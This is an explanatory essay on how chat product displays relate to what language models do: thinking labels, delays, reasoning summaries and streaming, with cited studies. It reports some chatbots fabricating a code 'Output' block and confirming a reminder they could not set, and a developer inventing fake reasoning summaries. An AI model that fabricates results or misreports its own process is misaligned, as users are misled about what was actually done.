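# Do chat interfaces misrepresent what the underlying model is doing?

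## What happens between a question and an answer in a chat product

A chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a computer program built around a large language model. The model is a mathematical function, fitted to a vast body of text, that takes in a passage and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The rest of the program prepares the passage, turns the model's output into words on a screen, and runs any features the company has added, such as web search or a store of facts about the user. The chat window also shows signs of work in progress, such as a "thinking" label, text that arrives a few words at a time, a panel of reasoning, or a notice that the product has remembered something. Whether these signs are accurate depends on what the program and the model are doing when they appear, most of which can be shown with one simple question.

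### One question, step by step

Companies keep many details of their chat products private, but OpenAI has released the gpt-oss models for anyone to download. *OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) documents the text format these models need, with the question "What is 2 + 2?" as its running example.

The model receives much more than that line. The text begins with a system message, which gives the model's name, the date its training data end, today's date and a level of reasoning effort. A developer message follows, with instructions from whoever runs the product ("Use a friendly tone", in one example) and a list of available tools. The user's question comes next. In a longer conversation the program adds the earlier messages, and a product with a memory feature may add stored notes about the user. All of this text is the context. The user usually sees only the question and the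 earlier messages.

The program cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. In the gpt-oss vocabulary, the digit 2 is token 17. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a stop token.

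*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that the rule for picking each token is a product setting, not part of the model. Some products always take the likeliest token. Others draw at random, with the probability of token i proportional to exp(z_i/T), where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. A T near zero almost always yields the top-scoring token, and a larger T yields lower-scoring tokens more often. The same question can therefore get different answers at different times even if the model hasn't changed.

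In OpenAI's example, the model's output for "What is 2 + 2?" is 36 tokens long. Eighteen of them form a note that reads, "User asks: 'What is 2 + 2?' Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." Ten are markers that separate the messages and label each with a channel. The user sees only the last eight, which read "2 + 2 = 4."

The note is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) describes it as ordinary generated text that follows a special marker. Software detects the marker and sends the text after it to a separate stream. In gpt-oss, even the effort setting is a line of text in the system message. On harder questions, the trace can be much longer than the answer. In a worked example on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*,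 the model generates 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, and the customer pays for about 3,300 tokens.

Companies often withhold the trace from users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show it to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. Many products instead show a summary of the reasoning, usually written by a second model, so a person who opens a reasoning panel may be reading a paraphrase of the trace. Anthropic's developer guide *Extended thinking* confirms that a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning.

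If someone asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model generates a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming a function and a place, followed by a stop token. The product, not the model, runs the function, adds the result to the context and starts the model again. Some products also pass the answer through filters. Lin notes that in the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, filters on the company's servers can interrupt or overwrite an answer on a politically sensitive topic. Most products stream the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it.

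### Interface, text and computation

It helps to distinguish the interface, the generated text and the computation. The interface is what the user sees, which here is eight tokens, perhaps with a label above them. The generated text is all 36 tokens the model produced, including the trace and markers. The computation is the arithmetic that produced each of those tokens. It consists of billions of multiplications and additions, none of it in English, that turn the context into a list of scores.

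People easily confuse the levels because the middle one reads like a description of the lowest. The words "Simple arithmetic" look like a record of how the model arrived at 4, but the model generated them by the same procedure as the rest of its text, and their presence in the context influenced what came next. They may or may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness, and only experiments can measure it.

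Someone who reads a reasoning summary and concludes "so that is how it worked this out" assumes both that the summary matches the trace and that the trace matches the computation. Either assumption can be false when the other is true. An excellent summary of an unfaithful trace still misleads readers about the computation. If a company published every trace in full, readers would no longer need the first assumption, but they would still need the second.

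Asking the product to explain itself does not solve this problem. OpenAI's guide tells developers to delete the trace from the context once the model has given its final answer, with an exception for tool calls. If the user then types "how did you get that?", the model generates an explanation without access to that trace. According to the 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context, while older ones dropped it. Even then, the explanation is new text and, like the trace, may or may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

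### Fixed weights and stored notes

The computation uses a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets them, and ordinary use does not change them. If a user writes "my sister's name is Ana, not Anna", the next reply gets the name right because the correction is now in the context. The weights have not changed, and they are the same for every user of that model.

Lin separates three things that people call memory. Parametric memory is the compressed, lossy record of the training text in the model's weights. Contextual memory is whatever the current context contains, and it lasts only as long as the text stays there. External memory consists of logs, profiles and documents that the product keeps outside the model and copies into the context when some rule selects them. Memory features in chat products, including ChatGPT's, are external memory.

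A chatbot's model does not learn from users' chats as it answers, but the provider may keep logs of those chats and use them to train a later model. Users need to know where their text is stored, who can read it and how long it is kept.

Few users could say what a chat product does between a question and an answer. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought that memory ended with the chat window. Others thought that their conversations went into the model's training data, and one of them worried about this. A third group, often with some technical background, described a process that extracts or summarizes points and stores them separately, which is close to how the feature works. Many admitted that they did not know, including an AI researcher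 who had never used the feature. The sample is small and mostly students, so it cannot show how common each belief is. It does show that these beliefs affect behaviour, since some participants opened a new chat to clear what the system remembered, which does not delete notes stored outside the chat.

### When a display misrepresents

"Misrepresent" suggests an intention to deceive, but the word is more useful without one. Four questions can be put to any display:

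1. What is its claim, stated or implied?
2. What do users come to believe when they see it?
3. What did the system do?
4. Could the difference between the belief and the fact change a decision, such as whether to check an answer, what to confide or what to pay for?

Answering the second question requires evidence from users, because a designer's intention is a poor guide to what people infer. The fourth question excludes trivial mismatches, such as a progress icon that doesn't spin at the speed of the processor, because no one bases a decision on them.

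Displays can go wrong in three ways:

- **False:** a block headed "Output" sits beneath program code that no computer ran.
- **True but incomplete:** three lines of summary stand in for 3,000 tokens of reasoning.
- **Accurate but misread:** a working link to a real page leads the reader to assume that the page supports the answer.

The false "Output" block comes from a real chat described in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025). A user gave eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot, which could not run code, returned a short program and a block of "Output" with two combinations. Each included a number that was not on the user's list (6 in the first, 14 in the second). In another chat, a user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot confirmed one for 2pm although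 it had no way to set reminders.

There is also evidence that users misread chat interfaces. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people, recruited among students at King's College London, use Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser to look up information and plan a day out. Participants found answers more trustworthy because of the citations but felt no need to open them.

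How a company can fix a misleading display depends on what is wrong with it. A company has to remove a false display. It can add the missing information to an incomplete one, though that makes the display longer. A display that is accurate but still misread is the hardest to fix, because it contains no error to correct and users may not read a further explanation either.

### What people believe already

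Users bring mistaken beliefs about chatbots with them, so a "thinking" label isn't to blame for all of these. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes the reply. Only 28% chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

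The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is partly right for chatbots with web search, which do look things up. But the retrieved pages are only added to the model's context; the model still generates the answer and can misstate their contents. Someone who thinks the answer came from a database has little reason to check it.

Using AI often seems to increase people's confidence more than their knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, about the same as guessing on true-or-false questions.

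The answer the pollsters counted as correct is itself incomplete. Lin lists six misconceptions, and the first is that language models are "just" next-token predictors. That description fits the loop, but it leaves out the further training, tools and retrieval that shape what a finished product can do. The other five are that models return the average of the internet; that they copy out memorized text; that they remember everything about a user, or nothing; that safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core; and that they think like humans, or understand nothing at all. Lin's paper is conceptual and has no survey data, so it doesn't show which misconceptions are most common. The ones about memory and human-like thought matter most for chat displays, because memory notices and "thinking" labels relate directly to them.

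Beliefs about how answers arise also affect how people ask. In a study by Seymour and colleagues, some participants wrote long prompts because they thought more detail in the prompt would produce more detail in the answer. Others kept their prompts short because they thought details get lost in long ones. Many blamed their own wording when an answer wasn't what they wanted. Random picking can change the answer to a repeated question even when the sources haven't changed, but participants commonly believed the answer would stay the same.

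O'Brien and colleagues looked for signs that users believed a chatbot had abilities it lacked. They searched 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot was free, ran on OpenAI's models, and could not access the web, run code or remember earlier sessions. A language model flagged candidates, and the researchers read 754 of them. In 450, the user wrote as if the chatbot had an ability it lacked, such as reading a web page (221 cases), running code (84) or recalling an earlier session (8). These counts are lower bounds, and some users may only have been testing the chatbot. Many current products can browse the web and run code, so the same requests would often be reasonable today. But that depends on how a company has set up a particular product, and two products with nearly identical chat windows can have different abilities.

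The replies often did not correct the user's mistake. A phrase search found an explicit refusal in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, though it misses softer admissions. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted an image or other non-text output, which is hard to fake in a text channel, and 25.3% when they wanted a web page read, which is easy to fake. Requests to read a page came from 144 IP addresses, and 26 of these were the source of such requests in more than one conversation. There were no repeat requests for non-text output from the same address. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people drop a false belief when they can see it fail, but acknowledge that users who received a plain refusal may instead have gone elsewhere.

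## Pauses and "thinking" messages before an answer

While a user waits for an answer, a chat product usually shows a thinking indicator, which may be an animation, a label or a timer. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) describes the indicators that five products used in May 2025. ChatGPT showed a pulsating black dot, Claude a pulsing star-like shape, Gemini a rotating star and progress bars, Meta AI a spinning wheel, and Perplexity a rotating shape resembling the pages of a book. Some products also showed a word such as "Thinking" beside the animation.

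### What can cause the wait

Engineers measure the wait as time to first token, the time between the user sending a message and the first piece of the answer appearing. Part of the wait may have nothing to do with the model, since the message may sit in a queue while the company's machines are busy, or a poor connection may delay it. The model then has to process the whole context before it produces anything, which takes longer if the user has pasted in a long document.

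A reasoning model generates a reasoning trace before its answer, so the user sees no answer until the trace is finished. At 25 tokens a second, a trace of 3,000 tokens would take two minutes. Each tool call, such as a web search, lengthens the wait, and one question can require many calls. Developers can also program a product to delay showing a finished answer.

One indicator can cover all of these delays because the program in the user's browser can start an animation whenever it has sent a message and received no answer text. A bare dot suggests only that an answer is on its way, which is true whatever the cause of the delay. The word "Thinking" suggests that the model is working on the problem, which is fair while it generates a trace but false while the message is in a queue.

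Some pauses carry information. Lai (2026), in *When AI Hesitates*, explains that reasoning models spend longer on problems that are harder for them. Lai and colleagues used this to look for bias, and found that the models used more reasoning steps on information that defies common stereotypes than on information that confirms it. Server load and network speed don't affect the number of steps. But a user sees only the total wait, which includes queueing and network delays as well as reasoning time.

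A timer does not separate them either, but it changes how the wait feels. *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026) compared showing people the time elapsed, the time remaining or no timer. Waits felt longer and more ambiguous without a timer, and a countdown frustrated people more than a count of elapsed seconds. The type of display did not affect how well they did on the task that followed.

### The labor illusion

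Years before ChatGPT, research on ordinary websites found that people value a result more when they see work go into it. Buell and Norton (2011) named this effect in *The Labor Illusion*. In their first experiment, they rebuilt a popular travel site under another brand and asked 266 people to search for the same trip. Everyone received the same flights at the same prices. One group got them immediately. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or one with a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares coming in. The program simulated the search and stretched the animation to fit the wait, so people who waited 60 seconds saw the same number of sites as people who waited 10.

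Participants then rated the value of the service on a 7-point scale. The average was 5.36 with the display of work and 4.96 with the bar alone. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, but the display group's average was higher at every wait length.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites that returned identical flights, one instantly and one after a wait, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, those figures fell to 42% and 23%. A majority therefore preferred the slow site when they could see it searching, even though waiting didn't get them better flights.

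Buell and Norton tested whether the display works simply by informing people that the site is doing more than they had assumed. Some of the 143 participants saw a message that the site was about to search 100 sites, with a list of names, and then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. They later guessed that it had searched about 53 sites, while people who watched the running display guessed 28. Yet those who watched the display valued the service more, rating it 5.13, compared with 4.49 from those who saw the message and 3.82 from those who had only the bar. A statistical analysis of the ratings was consistent with a chain in which the display makes people feel that the site is working hard for them, they feel grateful, and the gratitude raises their opinion of the service.

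Another experiment varied the amount of work itself. All 116 participants waited 30 seconds while the simulated service searched either 3 sites, returning 15 results, or 36 sites, returning 433, with the same best flight in both versions. Displaying the work raised perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89. The number of sites had no significant effect, although participants noticed the difference, guessing about 13 sites for the larger search and 7 for the smaller one. The effect of the display may still depend on the amount of work. The display made a clear difference with 36 sites (5.16 against 4.47) and no detectable one with 3 (4.65 against 4.44), but groups of about 30 people are too small to settle whether that contrast is real.

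The effect reverses when the result is bad, as Buell and Norton found with an invented dating site and 280 participants. Each participant received a "perfect match" with a compatibility score of 96.4% and a photo that other people had rated attractive, average or unattractive. After 15 seconds of displayed searching, participants shown an attractive match gave the service its highest rating, 4.06. Those shown an unattractive match rated it 2.47, well below the 3.24 it received from participants who got the same match instantly.

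This limit protects users only where they can see that the result is bad. Anyone can judge a photo or a fare at a glance, but a wrong answer about a drug interaction or a tax rule can look exactly like a right one, so the user may keep valuing the effort.

Companies have used the effect outside the laboratory. TurboTax, a US tax-preparation program, showed customers an animated progress bar while it appeared to check for deductions. The University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?* reports that a journalist writing in *The Atlantic* found that the animation did not contact the company's servers once it began, and that every customer saw the same one for the same length of time. The delay was meant to build confidence in the product, according to the University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017).

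### An experiment with 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Unlike travel sites, chatbots answer in conversation, where people are used to reading meaning into a pause. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (CHI 2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested the effect of a pause alone, with no list of steps or "thinking" label.

They built a chat window that resembled ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that generates no reasoning trace before it answers. When a participant sent a message, the program requested the answer immediately but held it in memory until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, showing a pulsing cursor in the meantime. The text then streamed at 25 tokens a second for everyone. The model did no more work in the 20-second version than in the 2-second one, and the same cursor appeared both while GPT-4o was generating text and while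 the text was waiting on a server to be shown.

The participants were US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. The researchers assigned each person one delay for every message and one of two task types. The creation tasks were writing a slogan, thinking up activities for distracted students, and filling in the missing middle of an article. The advice tasks were helping a coworker who can't focus at home, finding what was missing from a memo comparing a promotion with a job offer, and improving a reply to a friend who wants to become a full-time artist. The researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended, and a few others. They analysed the remaining 240 participants, about 40 for each combination of delay and task type.

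At the end, participants rated the answers on seven qualities, each on a 7-point scale. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20, and was significantly higher after both longer waits than after the shortest. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, but the ratings at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The paper's abstract and NYU Tandon's own account, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, both say the 2-second answers were rated less useful than slower ones in general, which the comparisons don't fully support.

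Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings: clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust in the information and whether the answers met expectations. The shifts in thoughtfulness and usefulness were small, about a third of a point or less. A strict correction for testing seven ratings would require a p-value of about 0.007. By that standard, the effect on thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is borderline and the effect on usefulness (p = 0.028) is not significant.

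The logs showed no effect of delay on how people used the chatbot. People with creation tasks sent more prompts than people with advice tasks (an average of 6.20 versus 5.14), but within each type of task, they sent about as many with 20-second waits as with 2-second waits. Nine in ten copied text from the chatbot at least once, and few edited a prompt or asked for a new answer. Delay didn't change any of these rates or how much workload and frustration people reported.

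Participants' comments suggest why the ratings moved. About 27% of people in the 2-second groups said they noticed a delay, compared with 66% in the 9-second groups and 82% in the 20-second groups. Of the 140 people who noticed, 63 said it made little or no difference. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, which was more common after longer pauses. A smaller number suspected a fault, including one person in a 20-second group who wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off". All these groups received the same kind of text from the same model.

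The experiment is good evidence that a pause with no content can make an answer seem more thoughtful. It is weak evidence that a pause makes people believe an answer, because trust did not change and Tan and colleagues did not check whether participants accepted more errors. *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026), a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen University, measured belief directly. Participants saw prepared answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds and decided whether to believe each one, knowing that half were wrong. Lavnikevich expected people to believe quick answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones. The results leaned that way in the text version, with 36 people, but not in the voice version, with 34. Neither result was statistically significant, though a study this small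 could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants believed 64.7% of the answers in the text version and 68.2% in the voice version, so they trusted the system too much regardless of timing.

People do not welcome pauses everywhere. Maslych and colleagues had participants talk aloud with virtual characters in virtual reality, with delays of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays worsened people's impressions, especially beyond 4 seconds. A loading icon with a processing sound did not significantly help, but responses seemed faster when the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see". The system played these gestures at random to simulate deliberation. Delay may also reduce engagement with text products. *AI 聊天不只拚算力 模擬人類「打字停頓」滿意度翻倍* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on chatbot design, links a doubling of the wait to a drop of about 1.3 percentage points in the chance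 that a user asked a follow-up question.

### The dispute over artificial delay

Tan and colleagues concluded that companies should tune delay instead of always reducing it. They suggest that makers of writing assistants and research tools might deliberately delay answers, and that a product might guess the user's type of task and adjust the wait to suit it. They link this to "positive friction", the idea that a small obstacle can make people stop and think.

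They also warn that people who take a slow answer for a considered one may trust slow systems more than they should, and that novices may be more exposed to this than experts. They cite a taxonomy of deceptive chatbot designs that includes "performative deliberation", meaning hesitation or slow pacing that simulates mental effort. They recommend that companies that shape timing to influence users either tell users so or give them control over it. They think a delay that comes from real computation needs little justification.

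The technology writer Mike Elgan thinks the warning does not go nearly far enough and wants chatbots to answer as fast as possible. *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the participants believed something untrue, and that the researchers offer designers a way to exploit this belief when the proper response is to correct it. Elgan accepts that software is full of loading animations and that some websites drag out a progress bar to sell a report. But many people suspect that chatbots, unlike progress bars, have minds, so a false pause feeds a larger false belief that can lead to emotional attachment.

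*Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) argues that designers often deceive users, and that some of this deception benefits the user as well as the developer. It calls for researchers to study such cases openly instead of treating all deception as malicious. On this view, a tax program that pauses to reassure a nervous customer may benefit the customer, provided that it really has checked the return.

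Much of the disagreement comes from confusing delays that give the user time to think with delays that make the answer look better. The first kind doesn't have to be hidden from the user to work. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people tried six openly imposed obstacles, such as having to contribute something before the chatbot helped. All six made writing slower and more laborious, but they also made people feel that the text was more their own, even though participants could see what was slowing them down.

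When a delay makes an answer look better, however, the improvement depends on the user misunderstanding the wait. It would probably shrink if a label read "This answer was ready seven seconds ago", though Tan and colleagues did not test one. Their data also provide little evidence that people use a bare pause to reflect. Only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay described using it productively, for example to plan the next question. On this evidence, a hidden delay mostly raises users' opinion of the same text, and Elgan is right to call that a trick.

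The objection is weaker against existing products. Elgan names no chat company that holds back finished answers, and companies have good commercial reasons not to, since slow answers annoy some customers. But users can make the mistake that Tan and colleagues documented even without an artificial delay. If a crowded server causes a 20-second pause, a user may still mistake it for deliberation. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI (2026)* makes a related point about typing dots, which imitate a person at a keyboard and encourage users to respond by reflex, whether or not anyone intends to deceive them.

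### Caring thoughts, expert thoughts and no thoughts

A pause leaves users to guess what is happening, but many products fill it with text. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text that describes the chatbot's intentions. They recruited 247 people in the United States and kept 234. Each participant told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, about a situation that had brought up a difficult feeling. The chatbot answered each message with a short piece of advice.

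Seventy-seven participants received the advice with no visible thoughts. The others first saw a panel with a moving animation, which displayed a "thought" for five seconds. One group of 77 saw caring thoughts. When a participant wrote about feeling overwhelmed by too many tasks, the panel began, "I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment". The remaining 80 saw expert thoughts. A participant who felt guilty about seeing too little of their parents read that the chatbot would be "relying on evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then advised setting aside regular time each week for calls or visits.

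GPT-4o wrote both the thoughts and the advice, using separate prompts. The advice prompt was the same in all three groups. The average ratings were as follows.

| Rating | Caring thoughts | Expert thoughts | No thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall perceived empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
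| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Caring thoughts significantly raised overall perceived empathy and warmth compared with no thoughts. Expert thoughts did not significantly raise either, but they raised the combined score for understanding and trust. Competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so they don't support Cox and colleagues' claim that visible thinking shapes perceived competence. That claim draws on written comments, in which participants in the expert group often called the chatbot competent or logical. The thoughts also had no significant effect on whether people felt respected or wanted to talk to the chatbot again.

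People who saw thoughts also sat through a five-second panel, while the no-thoughts group did not, so some of the difference between them could come from the wait, as it did for Tan and colleagues. Comparing the two groups that saw thoughts is fairer because both had the panel for the same time. Caring thoughts still scored about 10 points higher than expert ones on emotional responsiveness, and only the wording can explain that difference.

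Some participants drew conclusions about how the chatbot worked. One in the caring group felt it was "deliberating my circumstances". One in the expert group said the thoughts had confirmed that the chatbot's information came from sources it considered reliable. Cox and colleagues describe no step in which the chatbot consulted a source. GPT-4o wrote the sentence about psychological studies because a prompt had asked it to emphasise reliable knowledge and expert guidance.

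For others the thoughts backfired, much as the displayed search did on the dating site. The thoughts led one participant to expect a strategic, personal response, and the plain advice disappointed them because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Some people in the caring group found the sympathy fake or patronising.

### Why invented thoughts are no evidence of a process

The researchers prompted the model to describe the chatbot's "values and intentions" in one or two sentences, covering what it aimed to uphold and leaving out the exact reply. The model therefore generated the displayed thoughts in one run and the advice in another. The researchers could have swapped the caring thought for the expert one, or deleted it, without changing how the model produced the advice. They designed the study this way so they could change the thoughts and keep everything else the same.

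A reasoning trace is more closely connected to the answer than an invented thought is, because the trace is in the context when the model generates the answer. A researcher can edit the trace and see whether the answer changes, but can't run this test on an invented thought. If an invented thought fits the advice, that is because the two were generated in separate runs from the same message. Readers can learn from it how the designer wanted the chatbot to seem, but not how the chatbot produced the advice.

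The five-second "thinking" display was equally artificial. Cox and colleagues tried GPT-5, which can reason before it answers, but decided its responses were too slow for a flowing conversation. They used the faster GPT-4o instead and showed the display for a fixed time.

This was an experiment, and a researcher may need to invent a display to measure its effect. But at least one developer has done the same in a working product. In 2025, developers on OpenAI's forum complained that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, often returned no summary of its reasoning even when they had asked for a detailed one. In the thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the first developer reports an empty summary more than 90% of the time and posts an example in which the model generated 512 reasoning tokens but no summary. Another got summaries about a quarter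 of the time and said that users were otherwise left "waiting for minutes in a generic loading state".

The first developer then described a workaround in which a second language model wrote a "fake" summary for the interface whenever the real one was empty. That model had no access to o3's reasoning, which OpenAI does not release, so it could only produce something plausible. Users would sometimes see a summary based on a real trace and sometimes an invented one, presumably in the same panel and with nothing to tell them apart. OpenAI later attributed the fault to a change in the model's behaviour and reversed it, but some developers kept reporting empty summaries, including with GPT-5.

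One forum post cannot show how common this is, but the developer needed only one more call to a language model to do it. Someone might do the same without meaning any harm, because the alternative is a blank panel and an impatient user. Another developer in the same thread also had empty summaries but proposed a more honest solution. The system still sent a signal each time the model started reasoning, even with no summary attached, and the developer suggested using that signal to show that the model was "thinking". That label would be accurate, though less informative than a paragraph of invented reasoning.

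## Answers that appear word by word

Once a model starts its answer, most chat products stream it. This is one of the most accurate displays in a chat window, because a model that writes in order generates the first word before the second, and the text on the screen is what it has generated so far. Products stream answers to shorten the wait. At 25 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds to generate, but streaming lets the user start reading almost immediately.

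### From the model to the screen

In a typical system, the company's server sends each token to the user's device as soon as the model generates it. In *Andes*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024) replayed an hour of real traffic on a widely used server program, which delivered an average of 11.2 tokens a second. They estimate that people read about 4.8 tokens a second, so most of an answer is ready well before the reader gets to it.

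Andes, their own server system, uses this gap. When an answer is far enough ahead of its reader, the server can pause it and work on another user's. A "token pacer" on the reader's device stores the surplus text and releases it at reading speed, so words keep appearing during the pause. In the ideal case that Liu and colleagues calculate, the model works on each answer for only one second in every 2.3. More than half the time, words would appear on the screen while the model was generating nothing for that user. Only the pace is artificial, since the words and their order are still accurate, and few users would decide anything differently if they knew.

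Showing stored answers word by word departs further from what the model is doing. A company can save money by caching an answer and showing it again when someone else asks the same question. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined the public code of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. The code cut each stored answer into pieces, about fifteen for a longer one, and paused for 0.2 seconds after each piece "to mimic real streaming behavior". Visitors were meant to see an answer being written, although the model had written it earlier for someone else. This could affect a decision, because the stored text may be out of date, and a person who asks the same question twice as a check could mistake a second copy for independent confirmation.

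Software can also fake the process of writing. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) describes a chat program that received a finished response from OpenAI's service and then typed it out with hesitations, deletions and corrections. The program randomly chose which words to change and took replacements from a dictionary of synonyms. In a small preliminary study, participants preferred this version to one that typed without hesitating. They called it "thoughtful" and took the self-editing as a sign of intelligence and an ability to correct errors. But the display was false, because the program had not found any errors and made the edits only for show.

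Streaming can also misrepresent the order in which a model writes. Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and fill in many positions over several passes, so they may settle the end of a paragraph before its beginning. If a product showed such an answer arriving from left to right, it would display an order the model did not follow. This is a marginal problem as long as most chat products use models that write in order.

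### Does the model have any idea what comes next?

A chat model's text is generated one token at a time, but the computation behind each token can also represent words that are still several tokens away. Someone who watches a sentence appear word by word may therefore wrongly conclude that the model has computed nothing about how it will end.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the second line had begun, though they had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. This activity influenced what the model wrote, because when the researchers suppressed it, the model produced a different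 line, ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reviews the numbers behind this finding. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found signs of planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the planning in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

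Planning seems to depend on a model's size. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the Qwen-3 family of open models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights). They counted a model as planning only if it represented a later word in advance, and that representation both caused it to write the word and shaped the words leading up to it. One test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is the right next word only if "accountant" will follow. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest models always wrote "a".

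The models had more trouble with rhymes. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the internal activity for a rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of the second line did little to prepare for it. The models often represented a rhyme early without writing the line to lead up to it.

Other research on open models has produced similar results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked at the line break for information about the coming rhyme, and found a clear sign of planning there only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. *What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, including some with only a billion parameters. Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic result on four small models and found no plan at the line break, but describes this as a limit on that result rather than a refutation.

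These experiments therefore show that at least some models plan ahead on some tasks. They concern a single word or rhyme at most a line ahead, so they don't support the belief that the whole answer is ready before it appears. The models tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current models probably plan more if planning keeps growing with size. Reasoning models can also prepare more simply, by drafting the answer in their reasoning trace, but streaming looks the same however much the model has prepared.

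### The same text at different speeds

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested whether the way text appears changes what people think of it. Their 297 participants imagined themselves writing stories or business documents with an AI tool. Each person read ten passages and asked for a continuation of each. The continuations were prepared in advance, and the researchers randomly assigned how each one appeared:

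| Style | Speed (words per minute) | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | Forwards |
| Medium | 600 | Forwards |
| Fast | 6,000 | Forwards |
| Backwards | 600 | Last character first |
| Random | 600 | Characters in random order |

Zhou and colleagues found that people gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared at medium speed, slightly faster than most people read. They had predicted that display style would make no difference to judged quality. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in quality ratings after allowing for genre. The effect on reading comfort was much larger, at about 19%, and medium speed was again rated highest. Slow and medium text seemed more human-like than fast text. People trusted the tool less when its text appeared backwards or in random order.

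Some participants drew conclusions about the computer from how the text appeared. One enjoyed the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which suggested to them that the response was accurate. Another found "a lot more creativity" in text that appeared in random order. But the slow version did not score highest for quality, as we would expect it to if people simply rewarded apparent effort.

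An experiment by Jin and Gong (2026), *"Word-by-Word" or "Line-by-Line" Presentation?*, points to attention instead. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, people accepted AI responses more readily when the text arrived word by word than line by line, because they felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when they needed to understand the content.

### A lottery in the French chatbot arena

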